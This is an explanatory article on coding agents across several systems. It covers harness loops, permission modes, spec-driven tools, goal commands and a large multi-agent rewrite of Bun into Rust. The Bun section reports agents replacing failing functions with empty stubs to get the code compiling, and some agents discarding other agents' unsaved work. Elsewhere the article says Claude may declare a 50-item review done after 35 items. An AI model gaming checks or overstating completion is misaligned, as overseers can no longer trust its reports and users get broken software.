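# Agentic coding across several systems: setting goals and tools in advance, and the oversight that remains

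## How a coding agent works through a task across several systems

A coding agent is a language model that reads code, runs commands and edits files in a loop until it has completed a task. The model itself can only take in and produce text, so a program around it, called the harness, offers it tools, runs the actions it picks and enforces limits on them. A developer who types "fix the failing tests" gets back changed files rather than the advice a chatbot would give.

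Before the agent starts, people set its goal, the tools it may use, and the actions it may take without asking. Careless choices do little harm when the task is a small change to one program, because somebody can look at the result and discard it. They can do more harm in a large product, where many programs, databases and settings depend on one another and some are serving customers while the agent works. Practitioners disagree about how much to settle beforehand and how much to leave to a person watching the agent.

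### From completing lines to taking on tasks

Coding agents grew out of autocomplete. GitHub's Copilot, released in 2021, suggested the next line or block of code as a programmer typed, and the programmer accepted or rejected it. Chat windows inside the code editor followed. According to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026), agents were still mostly academic work in 2024 and became an established kind of product in 2025, once models had improved at long chains of reasoning and at requesting tools in a fixed format. OpenAI released Codex CLI, an agent for the terminal (the text window where programmers type commands), in April 2025. Other agents run on a remote machine, and OpenAI's *Building an AI-Native Engineering Team* describes a move from the developer's own computer towards cloud environments where several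 agents work at once.

Agents leave traces in public code, such as a file of standing instructions or a co-author credit on a change, so their spread is easier to count than that of autocomplete. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) searched for these traces in 128,018 projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, using data up to 21 February 2026 and excluding copies of other projects and any that were very small or dormant. They found agent files, or a setting that keeps such files out of the public copy, in 12.08% of the projects. Another 12,951 projects had traces of agents only in their record of changes, bringing the total to 22.20%. An earlier estimate by Robbes and colleagues was 15 to 20%.

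Only 61.03% of the projects with agent files also showed agents in their record of changes, so a search of those records evidently misses many users. The upper figure, 28.66%, assumes that the search misses the same proportion among projects without agent files, which raises the 12,951 to about 21,220 (12,951 ÷ 0.6103).

A single trace is enough to count a project as an adopter, so neither figure measures how much code agents write. Among projects with agent files and some visible agent activity, Robbes and colleagues found that about a quarter had an agent's mark on more than one change in five. The true numbers could well be higher, since developers can switch the marks off. The team also drew its list of projects in August 2025, so it missed newer ones, and adoption was highest among the youngest projects on the list. The count excludes private company code, where the evidence comes from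 the companies themselves. OpenAI, for example, says its teams now deliver in days some work that used to take weeks, but it also sells the tool they use.

### The agentic loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), by an OpenAI engineer, follows one small request through the loop. The user wants an architecture diagram in README.md, the file that introduces a project.

The harness first assembles a prompt containing general instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the limits on files and network access, any standing instructions from the developer, the name of the current folder, and finally the request. It sends this to the model, which returns either a message for the user, ending the turn, or a tool call, which is a request to run a command, edit a file or use an outside service. In Bolin's example, the model requests a command that prints the contents of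 README.md. The harness runs the command, adds both the request and the output to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt again. The model then uses the file's contents to select its next action, such as an edit, perhaps followed by a command to display the result. The cycle repeats until the model returns a plain message, such as a note that the diagram is in place. There may be hundreds of tool calls before then.

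The harness can insert a check before a tool call runs. It may show a person a permission prompt, or pass the action to a second model that approves or blocks it.

In *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, Valente (2026) built an agent called Ark for teaching and research, and its entire loop takes up 18 lines of code. On each pass, the program gets the next tool request from the model, runs the tool and records the output. When the model requests "finish", the program hands over the proposed change and ends the run. A run that reaches the maximum number of passes ends with an error. Ark solved 8 of the 10 tasks in Valente's own benchmark, so this simple design is enough for a working, if modest, agent, though commercial harnesses contain far more machinery.

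At 33 lines, Ark's standing instructions to the model are longer than its loop, and they grew by trial and error. In early versions, the model sometimes proposed edits to files it had never opened, so Valente added a sentence requiring it to read a file before changing it. Much of an agent's behaviour depends on plain text like this.

According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, an ordinary turn ends when Claude, the company's model, judges the task complete or needs more information. That judgement can be wrong, so people who want a more reliable check add a stop condition that doesn't depend on it, such as every test passing.

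### Long tasks and limited room

A language model keeps nothing between calls, so the harness resends the history each time. The history and the model's response must both fit into the context window, the maximum amount of text (counted in tokens, or word fragments) that the model can handle in one call. A task that touches many files can fill the window. Codex and Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) then compact the conversation by replacing the long history with a shorter version, and continue from there.

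Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed instructions from early in a conversation may not survive compaction, and recommends putting lasting rules in a context file, which the agent loads at the start of each session. If a developer says only in the first message that nobody may touch the payments table, the summary produced by compaction may omit that rule.

Subagents are another way to save space in the main agent's context window. A subagent is a separate run of the loop with its own context window, usually a fresh one. It works on part of the task and returns a summary. The main agent could send a subagent into each of several large codebases and receive a few short reports instead of thousands of lines of code. The main agent then works from those reports, so it doesn't see details the subagents left out.

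### Where people set the goal, the tools and the permitted actions

Claude Code and Codex have similar places for setting the three advance decisions. Both can also use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting an agent to outside tools and data.

| Decision | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The prompt, plus standing instructions in CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md | The prompt, plus standing instructions in AGENTS.md and the user's config.toml |
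| Tools | Built-in tools for files, search, commands and the web; MCP servers that people add | Built-in command, planning and web search tools; MCP servers from config.toml |
| Permitted actions | A permission mode, plus allow rules in .claude/settings.json | A sandbox (an enclosed environment that limits files and network access) and an approval mode |

Claude Code's permission mode determines how often the agent asks a person for approval. In manual mode, it asks before editing a file or running a shell command. Another mode allows file edits and common file operations but asks before running other commands. In plan mode, the agent explores and proposes a plan without editing the source code. Recent versions start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode by default. In this mode, a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks those it rates as risky, so the person sees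 few prompts. An allow rule permits only one class of command, such as the one that runs the tests. Companies can also set these policies for all their users.

The harness applies these permission rules whatever the model produces, whereas the goal and CLAUDE.md are text and work only as far as the model acts on them. The harness's protection has gaps where an agent reaches beyond the local machine. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only the harness's own command tool. MCP tools have to supply their own safeguards. An agent may therefore be unable to write outside its folder but still have an open connection to a company's customer database.

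Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, and a developer can restore that copy with a couple of keystrokes. Anthropic says this doesn't work for actions on remote systems, such as databases and deployments, and points users to the permission settings for those.

### One field in four repositories

Take an online shop that has always stored part of each delivery address under the name `zip`, the American term. It now sells abroad and wants to call the field `postal_code`. The shop keeps its code in four repositories, a repository being a store of code with its full history of changes:

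- The database repository defines the shop's tables, among them a table of addresses with a column called `zip`.
- The orders service is the program that reads and writes that table.
- The website exchanges addresses with the orders service in messages that have their own `zip` field, and displays them at checkout.
- The deployment settings fix which version of each program runs on which machines. They also configure a nightly job that reads the `zip` column and sends the day's addresses to the parcel carrier.

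A change to any of these systems goes through the same stages. The agent edits a working copy and runs the tests, small programs that check whether the code behaves as intended. It then opens a pull request, a proposed change that others can review before it joins the main version. Finally, deployment replaces the old version with the new one on the machines that serve customers.

With the four repositories in one folder, an agent would probably begin by searching for "zip". Some hits will refer to compressed archives rather than addresses, so the model has to request the surrounding code to tell them apart. The agent then edits the code, runs the tests, makes a few repairs and opens four pull requests, and none of these steps is hard for a current agent.

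Four pull requests cannot take effect at the same moment. Barnett writes in *Backward compatible database changes*, a guide for the database company PlanetScale, that program code and database changes never go live as a single unit. If each depends on the other, the program produces errors until the slower one catches up. A change to a large table may take hours, occasionally more than a day. Even the orders service alone doesn't switch over instantly if it runs on many machines, because old and new copies run side by side for a while.

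### The safe order

Engineers have a standard method for this, which Barnett calls "expand, migrate, and contract" and Hodgson (2023) calls Expand/Contract. Hodgson presents it as a way to make a breaking change without stopping everything for one big release. The shop first adds support for the new name, then moves everything over to it, and finally removes the old one.

1. The database gets a new, empty column `postal_code` next to `zip`. The column has to accept blanks or have a default value, because the orders service that is running at this point will go on saving addresses without it.
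2. The orders service starts writing every new address to both columns. It still reads `zip`.
3. A script copies the old values across, for all the addresses that customers saved before step 2.
4. Every reader moves. The orders service reads `postal_code`, and for a time it sends and accepts both field names in its messages to and from the website. The website switches to the new name, and so does the nightly job in the deployment settings.
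5. Once nothing uses `zip` any more, the orders service stops writing it and removes it from its messages.
6. The database drops the `zip` column.

Step 2 has to come before step 3. If the script ran first, any address a customer saved between the copying and the start of the double writing would have a blank `postal_code`, and nobody would notice the gap until the parcel carrier complained. On a big table, the copying is best done in small batches over a longer period so it doesn't slow the live shop.

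Until the end of step 4, the team can restore the previous version of any program without losing an address, because the old column, `zip`, is still complete. After step 5, that column starts to go out of date. Barnett waits for a few days to pass without problems before the final drop.

The messages between the orders service and the website need to be changed in the same way as the database, though teams may be more likely to forget this with messages. Thoughtworks' *API expand-contract* (2021) reported that the pattern was familiar for databases but that few teams applied it to APIs, the agreed formats in which programs exchange data.

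So the rename that looked like four pull requests is now about eight separate changes, and several of them have to wait until an earlier one is live everywhere. SQL, the language of most databases, has a command that renames a column in one line, but PlanetScale doesn't support it. PlanetScale's *Handling table and column renames* takes users through much the same series of changes instead. The software company GitLab also warns its engineers against the plain rename. GitLab's *Avoiding downtime in migrations* explains that running programs may keep using the old name during or after the change.

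### What happens if the old column goes too early

Suppose the pull request for the database goes live first and immediately removes `zip`. When the next customer opens the checkout page, the page sends a request to the orders service, which queries the database for `zip`. The column no longer exists, so the query fails and the customer sees an error page. Nobody can save a new address either. This can happen even if the website's code is correct and passes all its tests. The nightly job also fails, but hours later, when there may be no one at work to notice.

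Reversing the database change recreates the `zip` column but leaves it empty. Unless the team had already copied the values elsewhere, it has to recover them from a backup. For this sort of reason, GitLab classes removing a column as destructive and hard to roll back, and spreads the removal over three releases.

GitLab's procedure also protects programs that are already running when a column is dropped. GitLab's programs use Rails, a widely used framework that reads a table's column list when a program starts and keeps it in memory. A copy of the program that started before the drop can still expect `zip`, even if its code no longer mentions the column. GitLab's first release therefore tells the program to ignore the column, the second removes the column, and the third deletes the instruction to ignore it. An agent would miss this problem if it searched the orders service for "zip", found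 nothing and concluded that the column was safe to drop.

GitLab may have run into part of this problem. On 6 January 2025 its public site returned errors for 16 minutes. The incident record, GitLab's *2025-01-06* (2025), attributes the errors to a database problem after a migration, which is a scripted change to a database. GitLab's follow-up, *Update "Avoiding downtime in migrations" docs*, expanded the explanation of why programs must ignore a column before anyone drops it. This suggests that a column was dropped too early, although the incident summary is less specific.

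In the shop example, the one-line SQL command fully meets the goal "Rename zip to postal_code", at least in the database. If the agent can only work with files, tests and pull requests, the worst it can do is propose that command in a pull request, where a reviewer might catch it. If it also has a connection to the live database and an allow rule that covers database commands, it could run the command within seconds. A current model's training data may well cover the expand-and-contract pattern, since engineers have written about it for years. But that data won't show that a nightly job reads the column, or whether last week's version of the orders service is still running somewhere. Those facts have to reach the prompt, either because someone wrote them down beforehand or because the agent looked for them.

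## The case for writing the specification first

A request as short as "Rename zip to postal_code" leaves out details that an agent has to search for or guess. Advocates of spec-driven development want people to supply those details before any code exists by writing a specification, a statement of what the software must do. People review the specification and store it beside the code, and the agent works from it.

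Advocates of writing the specification first argue that an agent can produce code in seconds, so the scarce thing is a clear account of what somebody wants. "Code is cheap, show me the markdown," writes the blogger gyliu513 (2025), reversing a line by Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux. Markdown is the plain text format used for most specifications. On this view, the code is a by-product, and the specification is what should be maintained because it holds the constraints, the trade-offs and the test of success. GitHub's *What is Spec-Driven Development?* calls specifications "executable", meaning that an agent can build working software directly from them.

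The advocates also worry that an agent's guesses will go unnoticed. Kilo's *Spec-Driven Development*, a vendor's teaching page, describes a feature that compiles and passes its tests, but its data model rests on assumptions the developer would never have made. Three days in, the feature needs a rewrite. Kilo says the agent wasn't at fault because it did what the developer asked.

Even a developer who explains everything in a chat loses the explanation when the session ends. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* that teammates then can't review it and later agents can't read it. They interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built tools for the method, and analysed 99 relevant Reddit posts and comments and 266 public repositories. They also explain why the idea has come back. Software engineers have tried to put specifications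 before code for five decades, but the specifications took too much work to write, went out of date and were hard to trace to the code. An agent can read ordinary prose and draft a specification in minutes, so writing one may no longer take too much work, but this has no obvious effect on the other two problems.

Advocates differ over how long teams should maintain a specification. *Spec-Driven Development* (Piskala, 2026) distinguishes three levels. A "spec-first" team writes the specification before the code and may then drop it, while a "spec-anchored" team keeps the two consistent. At the "spec-as-source" level, people edit only the specification and leave the code to the agent.

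### From the specification to the finished code

Spec Kit, GitHub's free toolkit, divides the work into stages, and each stage before coding produces a text file that the next stage uses.

The user first types a short description, which the agent expands into a specification. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025) tells users to stick to the "what" and the "why" at this stage and leave the technical details for later. The specification contains user stories (short accounts of what a user wants to do), edge cases, numbered requirements, assumptions and measurable outcomes, according to Plannotator's *GitHub Spec Kit*, a third-party guide. An optional command makes the agent ask structured questions about the vague parts, which is probably the best chance to catch the agent's guesses before they turn into code.

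Next comes the plan for how to build the software. The user gives a technical direction, and the agent works out the architecture and chooses the technology. The blogger ice-ice-bear (2026) lists the resulting files, which include one for the data model and a folder for "contracts". The agent then breaks the plan into a task list. Another optional command checks whether the documents are consistent and complete.

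During implementation, the agent does the tasks in order of dependency. In Conductor, Google's tool, the agent ticks off each task in the plan file as it goes, so a developer can stop and resume later, even on another machine (Ballinger, Kornder and Aitbayev, *Conductor*, 2025). The file should also help when the harness compacts a long conversation, because the list of remaining tasks doesn't depend on the summary.

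The last step is to check the code against the specification. Conductor has had an automated review for this since February 2026. According to *Conductor Update* (Aitbayev, Shanware and Kornder, 2026), the review compares the new code with the specification, the plan and the team's style guides, runs the tests, and sorts the problems by severity. Much of this checking relies on a model reading prose and code, and the model can misread either. One tool maker told Agarwal and colleagues about a checking command that worked roughly half the time.

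In the textbook version, a person reviews the result at every transition between phases. *An Introduction to Spec-Driven Development*, from the American insurance company GEICO, makes this one of the method's defining features. Review is looser in practice. Of the 21 people Agarwal and colleagues interviewed, seven approved each phase, sometimes after only skimming it, while ten approved the specification and then let agents implement it with little supervision.

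### Spec Kit, Kiro and Conductor

Kiro, Amazon's code editor and command-line agent, has similar stages built in. The table draws on the makers' own pages and on the comparison by Agarwal and colleagues, who read the Spec Kit and Conductor documentation as it stood in early July 2026 and Kiro's in October. The lengths are medians for specifications in public repositories.

| | Spec Kit | Kiro | Conductor |
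|---|---|---|---|
| Works with | About 34 coding agents | Kiro's own editor and command-line tool | Antigravity CLI, Claude Code and others |
| Files for one piece of work | spec.md, plan.md, tasks.md | requirements.md, design.md, tasks.md | spec.md, and a plan.md that includes the tasks |
| Approval | The user starts each stage | Between phases | Specification, plan and each phase of the work |
| Afterwards | The team chooses whether to update or just keep the file | The team updates one specification per feature | The team archives or deletes the file after review |
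| Check | On request | Optional tests based on the requirements | Tests before code, a manual check per phase, and an automated review |
| Median length | 1,286 words | 877 words | 290 words |

Kiro has the strictest rules for wording. According to Kiro's *Concepts*, its requirements file uses EARS, a notation with fixed sentence patterns such as "When a customer saves an address, the system shall store the postal code." Such sentences are easy to turn into tests. Kiro is less strict about approval than the table suggests, because it also offers a quick plan. Plannotator's *Kiro Specs* notes that this option creates the same files without stopping between phases.

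Conductor has changed the most. It began as an extension for Google's Gemini CLI, with a fixed sequence of commands. On 16 July 2026, *Evolving Spec-Driven Development* (Shanware, Aitbayev and Kornder, 2026) announced a plugin that works with several agents and writes the specification and plan during an ordinary conversation. The old commands still work. The approval row describes the earlier version, and a conversation may well make the approval points less distinct.

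Agarwal and colleagues found specification files in more than 73,000 public repositories, but many projects seem to try the method only briefly. Of 171 openly licensed Kiro projects with at least ten stars (GitHub's bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity), only 13 had changed their requirements ten or more times. Public code may be a poor guide to how companies use Kiro in private.

### Context files and maps of dependencies

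Some of what an agent needs to know is the same for every task, so teams put it in a context file such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md instead of repeating it in each specification. The spec-driven tools have their own versions. Spec Kit has a "constitution" of principles, constraints and quality gates. In Conductor's set-up, teams describe the product and its users, the languages and databases, and working habits such as writing tests before code.

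The model receives the context file with every call, so each line takes up room in the context window even if it is irrelevant to the task. Claude Code also reads CLAUDE.md files from the folders above the one it starts in, so a team can keep shared rules in a top folder and exceptions in each repository below.

mabl, a company that sells software-testing tools, describes a set-up of this kind for its own 25 engineers and more than 100 repositories. Before it, an agent told to add a report to the web app would build something from scratch, unaware of the existing services for fetching data and producing PDFs. mabl now keeps a shared repository of engineering guides, design patterns and standard workflows at the root, above all the others. Each repository below has a CLAUDE.md that explains its purpose, its main components, its build commands and which other repositories depend on it. Some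 include recipes, such as ten steps for adding a new API endpoint (an address at which one program answers requests from others).

mabl also maintains a dependency map of more than 850 lines. It covers 79 repositories and records which ones depend on which, who owns each database table, and in what order to release changes. An agent working on a feature looks up which repositories it has to change, which pull request must merge first (a shared library before the programs that use it), and whom to ask for a review.

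The vendor mabl reports that the share of failures in which an agent lost track of conventions mid-task fell from about 40% to under 5%. It doesn't explain how it classified the failures, and the share could also have fallen because other kinds of failure grew.

For the online shop, the agent would learn from a map like this that the orders service depends on the database. It might not learn about the nightly job, because a list of table owners may not include everyone who reads a table. A merge order for the repositories isn't enough either, because the rename changes the database repository twice, once to add a column and much later to drop one, and the orders service three times. That sequence is specific to this change, so somebody has to write it down.

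### A specification for the postal code

A short specification for the shop could look like this:

In an example specification, an agent is asked to rename the address field `zip` to `postal_code` because the shop now sells abroad and the American name no longer fits. Customers should notice nothing, and they must be able to check out and save addresses throughout the change. Every saved address must keep its value, character for character, and the nightly job must go on sending the day's addresses to the parcel carrier in the carrier's current file format. The release has seven steps, each starting only when the previous one is live on every machine: (1) the database gets an empty `postal_code` column, and both columns accept blanks; (2) the orders service writes both columns and reads `zip`; (3) a script copies the old values across in small batches; (4) the orders service reads `postal_code`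 and sends and accepts both names in messages; (5) the website and nightly job switch to `postal_code`; (6) the orders service stops writing `zip` and removes it from messages; and (7) the database drops `zip`. The agent must leave code alone where "zip" means a compressed archive, must not change which postal codes the checkout page accepts, and must run nothing on the live database. A database engineer starts the copying script and approves the final drop. There are four acceptance criteria. Before step 4, no address has different values in the two columns. Before each database change, the orders service then running passes its tests against the changed table. The old and new nightly jobs produce identical files for the same addresses. Before step 7, the database log shows seven days without a query that uses `zip`.

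The one-line SQL rename satisfied the original request, but it breaks the specification's release order and fails its second criterion, because the running orders service would still look for `zip`.

The gap involving the carrier's file is easier to miss. If the file has a heading called `zip`, a thorough agent might rename that too, and the carrier's system might then reject the whole file. The third requirement settles whether to rename the heading. Another problem arises if the `zip` column requires a value. If the first step left it that way, the orders service could no longer save an address once it stopped filling the column in. The exclusions address the opposite risk, that an agent does too much. Since the stated purpose is selling abroad, it might reasonably loosen the checks on foreign postal codes as well.

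The specification still has gaps where its writer didn't know there was a question. Suppose the accounts department runs a monthly report from a program outside the four repositories, and the report reads `zip`. The specification wouldn't mention the report, a search of the code wouldn't find it, and seven days of logs could easily miss it. The rule about the live database is only text, so the shop should also enforce it through the agent's permissions.

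In GitHub's Spec Kit, the release order belongs in the plan rather than the specification, because it describes how to make the change, not what the change should achieve. Most users don't separate the two. Agarwal and colleagues had a language model judge 1,000 specifications and estimated that 77.6% of those in their sample of repositories contained implementation detail. Interviewees added it for complex tasks and for things an agent couldn't infer, such as internal APIs. But a detailed specification goes out of date sooner, because class names and library versions change while the intended behaviour stays the same.

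### Objections and replies

A common complaint is that the method produces long documents that nobody reads. Agents write most of them, and agents are wordy. Only seven of the 21 interviewees read their specifications in full, and the rest mostly skimmed them or handed the review to other agents. In the public repositories, bots wrote 68.5% of the comments on particular lines of a specification. People may read a specification without commenting, or discuss it elsewhere.

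Some advocates reply that specifications are partly meant to be skimmed. One tool maker told Agarwal and colleagues that the problem statement, key decisions and acceptance criteria express the intent, and the rest is for the agent. Another common answer is to skip the method for small tasks, as most users already do. For the shop's change, a person could read the requirements, exclusions and acceptance criteria in a minute or two, though the release order also deserves a careful look.

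The reply works only if somebody reads those parts. In *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026), the specification is the source of both the code and the tests that check it. If an agent misunderstands the task when it drafts the specification, the same mistake can end up in both the code and the tests, so the tests won't catch it. Approving the specification without reading it removes the one point where a person decides what the system should do.

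Specifications can also become outdated. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a specification that sets login sessions to expire after 30 minutes. A later change deliberately extends the limit to 60 minutes, but nobody updates the document, so the next agent to read it works from a false description.

GEICO's answer is to change the specification first and treat it as correct wherever the code disagrees with it. Kiro's *Best Practices* describes a routine for this, in which the developer updates the requirements, then has Kiro revise the design and the tasks. Following this rule in the session example would add back the 30 minutes. The rule also depends on nobody ever changing the code directly, but one interviewee said that for an urgent repair "there is no time for spec-driven development".

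A few practitioners prefer to throw specifications away once the code is done. That seems right for the postal code. After the final drop, an old instruction to write both columns can only confuse an agent that finds it, though a short note on why the shop made the change might still be useful.

Other critics see a return to the waterfall model, in which developers finish all the requirements before starting on the design, and the design before the code. People often find out what they want only once they see something working. The toolmakers reply that their specifications are small and easy to revise. Kiro's *Requirements First* explains how to change the requirements after the design exists and adds that "iteration is part of the process". Conductor lets users edit the plan during the work. These are fair answers for a single change, which is what most of these specifications cover, but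 three of the interviewees specified a whole system before writing any code, in some cases over months.

Planning still takes time and tokens, even when drafting is easy. One team on Reddit reported that the method used two to three times as many tokens as direct prompting and took about twice as long. "We couldn't prove it improved the code," the team concluded. Of the 21 interviewees, 18 said that specifications made agents more reliable, but they couldn't separate this from the improvement in the models over the same period. Controlled experiments, covered in a later section, are a better guide.

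Agarwal and colleagues suggest that much of the benefit may come from making the developer think through the goal before handing it over. If they're right, an agent's ordinary plan mode might work nearly as well. For the shop, the important step would be for somebody to ask who else reads the `zip` column, regardless of which file records the answer.

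## The case for a checkable goal and an unattended run

A carefully considered goal can be short. Some practitioners write down only what must be true at the end and how to check it, and let the agent decide how to get there. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* contrasts this with an ordinary prompt, after which Codex does the next thing, reports back and waits. With a goal, Codex checks the result after each turn and continues until the goal is met. One of OpenAI's examples is to get a shop's checkout below 120 milliseconds on a benchmark while the tests still pass. Nobody could write out the steps for that beforehand, because each one depends on the last measurement.

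Supporters of this view also think that interrupting an agent wastes much of what it can do. In *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment*, Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026) give the example of code that fails to compile. An agent that sees the error can repair the code and try again, perhaps several times, before anyone looks at the result. It can also look up a missing fact or install a missing tool. If a person has to approve each command, the agent is more or less a chatbot again. Vyskočil and colleagues argue that the same model gives better answers when it can correct itself this way, though they offer no measurements.

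### The Ralph loop

The practice spread from a single line of code. In July 2025 Huntley, in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, published a loop named after a boy in *The Simpsons*:

`while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done`

This loop starts Claude Code with the instructions in a file, waits for it to finish, and starts it again with the same instructions. It has no stop condition, so it runs until a person ends it.

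Each session begins with an empty context window, so anything later sessions need has to be in a file. One file lists the outstanding work in order of priority, and another explains how to build and run the program. The agent reads both, picks the most important item, does only that, tests it, updates the list and saves the change. Huntley also has the agent write down why each test exists, so that a later session can judge whether to keep it. He calls the tests "backpressure", his term for anything that automatically rejects bad code.

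Huntley used the Ralph loop to build a new programming language, and he reports several problems. Some mornings the code didn't compile. The agent wrote placeholders instead of working functions, or built things that already existed because its search had missed them. He threw away the list of work several times and had the agent write a new one. His worst mistake was a specification that defined one keyword in two conflicting ways, which he noticed only after a month. So the loop still needs specifications, which Huntley writes in a long conversation with the agent before the loop starts. He then trusts the agent to choose the order of work.

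Dex (2026), in *A Brief History of Ralph*, reports mixed results from the same method. He spent about an hour on a document of coding standards, then left an agent running in a loop to bring an untidy codebase into line with it. After six hours the agent reported that it had finished. Colleagues liked the result, but it soon conflicted with other people's changes and nobody merged it. Dex now prefers to wake up to one small improvement rather than 50. He also tried the loop with specifications he hadn't really read, got poor software, and concluded that the method doesn't suit people who are still exploring what they want.

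In December 2025 Anthropic released its own version as a plugin, which has 196,527 installs according to Anthropic's *Ralph Loop*. The plugin feeds the prompt back into the same session whenever the agent tries to stop. Dex complained that this missed the point of the original, which was to do small pieces of work in separate context windows.

### Goals in Codex and Claude Code

Codex and Claude Code now both have a `/goal` command. OpenAI shipped the Codex version on 30 April 2026 and made it generally available on 21 May (Vaughan 2026, *The /goal Command and the Verification Problem*).

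OpenAI recommends six parts for a goal: the outcome, the evidence that proves it, what must not get worse, which files and tools the agent may use, how to choose the next attempt, and when to give up and report. Anthropic asks for a measurable end state, a way to prove it has been reached, and any constraints, in at most 4,000 characters. The two companies' products differ more in who decides that the work is done than in what a goal should contain.

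| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The working model, after comparing the goal with the evidence | A separate, smaller model that reads the conversation after each turn |
| Can it run a check itself? | Yes | No |
| Limit on the run | A token budget | A turn or time limit written into the condition |
| Signs of being stuck | A turn without a tool call stops the next automatic turn | Several turns without a tool call, or a verdict that the goal is impossible |

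Each design has a weakness. In Codex, the model that did the work also declares it finished. Claude Code's evaluator didn't do the work, but it sees only the conversation. The harness puts real command output there, so the agent can't simply invent a test result, but the evaluator might mistake a run of half the tests for a full run. For a firmer check, Claude Code users can set up a Stop hook, which can run a script at the end of every turn, so that the result doesn't depend on a model's judgment.

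The limits also differ in strength. When a Codex goal reaches its budget, the agent should stop substantive work and summarise what it has done, and OpenAI warns against treating a spent budget as completion. In Claude Code, "stop after 20 turns" is part of the condition, so it works only if the models keep count of the turns.

A goal doesn't change the agent's permissions. In Claude Code's manual mode, an overnight run would stop at the first command that needs approval, so Anthropic suggests combining goals with auto mode. If the server is overloaded, Claude Code retries three times and then pauses the goal, which may stay paused until someone comes in the next morning.

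Long runs still need notes. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* recommends a plan file with milestones small enough to finish in one loop, each with a command to check it. If the check fails, the agent fixes the problem before continuing. The file also records decisions, so the agent doesn't keep switching between two designs.

### Dividing the work among many agents

A goal keeps one session going, but long sessions go wrong in predictable ways, according to Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026). Claude may address only 35 of the 50 items in a security review and declare the job done. It tends to favour its own findings when asked to check them. It may also lose a constraint from the original request when the harness compacts the conversation.

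Anthropic's remedy, released in late May 2026, is the dynamic workflow. Claude writes a short program that starts subagents, collects their results and determines what runs next. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* explains that this keeps the plan in the program instead of the model's context window, where compaction could damage it. A run can involve dozens or hundreds of agents. In one of Anthropic's examples, agents keep fixing errors until a check passes or two rounds in a row make no progress. In manual mode, a person sees the planned phases and approves them before each run, while in auto mode only the first launch needs approval.

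Agents that work at the same time can overwrite each other's files. Software Mansion's *Going 10x*, a practitioners' guide, suggests giving each agent its own cloud machine, full copy of the repository, or worktree, which is an extra working folder attached to the same repository. It also warns that reviewing changes becomes the bottleneck once several agents are producing them. Anthropic says that workflows may use many more tokens and that most ordinary coding tasks don't need a workflow.

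### The rewrite of Bun

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the best-documented large run. Bun is a program for running and packaging JavaScript code. It has more than 22 million downloads a month, and Claude Code runs on it. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought the project in December 2025. He used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, so he is an interested party.

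Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and memory leaks and crashes kept recurring. Rust's compiler rejects many memory-management mistakes, but Sumner estimated that a rewrite would take three engineers who knew the code about a year, with no other improvements in the meantime. He gave the model a week's trial instead and soon decided to go ahead with the rewrite.

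Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate each pattern in the Zig code into Rust. Claude wrote the result up as a porting guide. A workflow then examined how long each piece of data has to stay in memory and recorded that in a second file. Sumner read both files and tried the process on three of the 1,448 Zig files before starting on the rest.

About two minutes into the full run, the agents began to undo each other's work. They shared one working copy, and some ran commands that set aside or discarded all the agents' unsaved changes. Sumner changed the workflow to forbid those commands and divided the agents among four worktrees, with 16 in each. At their peak, the 64 agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute.

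For each piece of code, one agent wrote the Rust and at least two others reviewed it. The reviewers saw only the change, without the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. Another agent then fixed it. In one case, new code passed a block of memory to a library for closing and freed it immediately. The library would have kept using the freed memory, then freed it a second time. The code compiled, but a reviewer caught the error.

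None of the Rust code worked at first. Splitting the program into parts exposed about 16,000 compiler errors, which became the next workflow's task list. Gergely reports in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that agents worked through them from midnight until 11:30 a.m., while Sumner and his team got some sleep. However, Sumner's log shows no commits (saved changes) between six and eight that morning, and he blames the project's uneven pace on a disk setting he forgot to raise.

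When told to get everything to compile, the agents also took bad shortcuts. They replaced some of the failing functions with empty ones and wrote long comments to justify other workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

The last stage was Bun's test suite. In two days, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. On 14 May 2026, 11 days after the start, every test passed on all six platforms. The Linux run alone included 60,624 tests with nearly 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, tried some commands by hand and merged a change of more than a million lines. He had used about 50 workflows, costing around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

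By July, the team had found and fixed 19 regressions, things that had worked in the Zig version but broke in the Rust one. In one case, an agent had put in 64 as a placeholder where the Zig code had 2,048, which cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit some real projects exceeded. Neither the reviewers nor the tests had caught it. But the Rust version also fixed 128 bugs that were still in the last Zig release. Willison (2026) confirmed in July that copies of Claude Code contained the Rust version, so it was already in wide use, although Bun had not yet included it in a numbered release.

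### Why Bun suited this method

The old program was already an exact account of what the new one should do. Sumner asked for a nearly mechanical translation, so an agent could read the Zig code when in doubt, and a reviewer could compare the two versions. Huntley had to write such an account himself for his programming language, and his mistake in it went unnoticed for a month.

The test suite was just as important. It was written in TypeScript, so it could test the Rust version unchanged. Many projects would have to translate their tests along with the program, and the same misunderstanding could end up in both. The work also divided neatly into files, compiler errors and failing tests, and nobody depended on the new version while it was broken.

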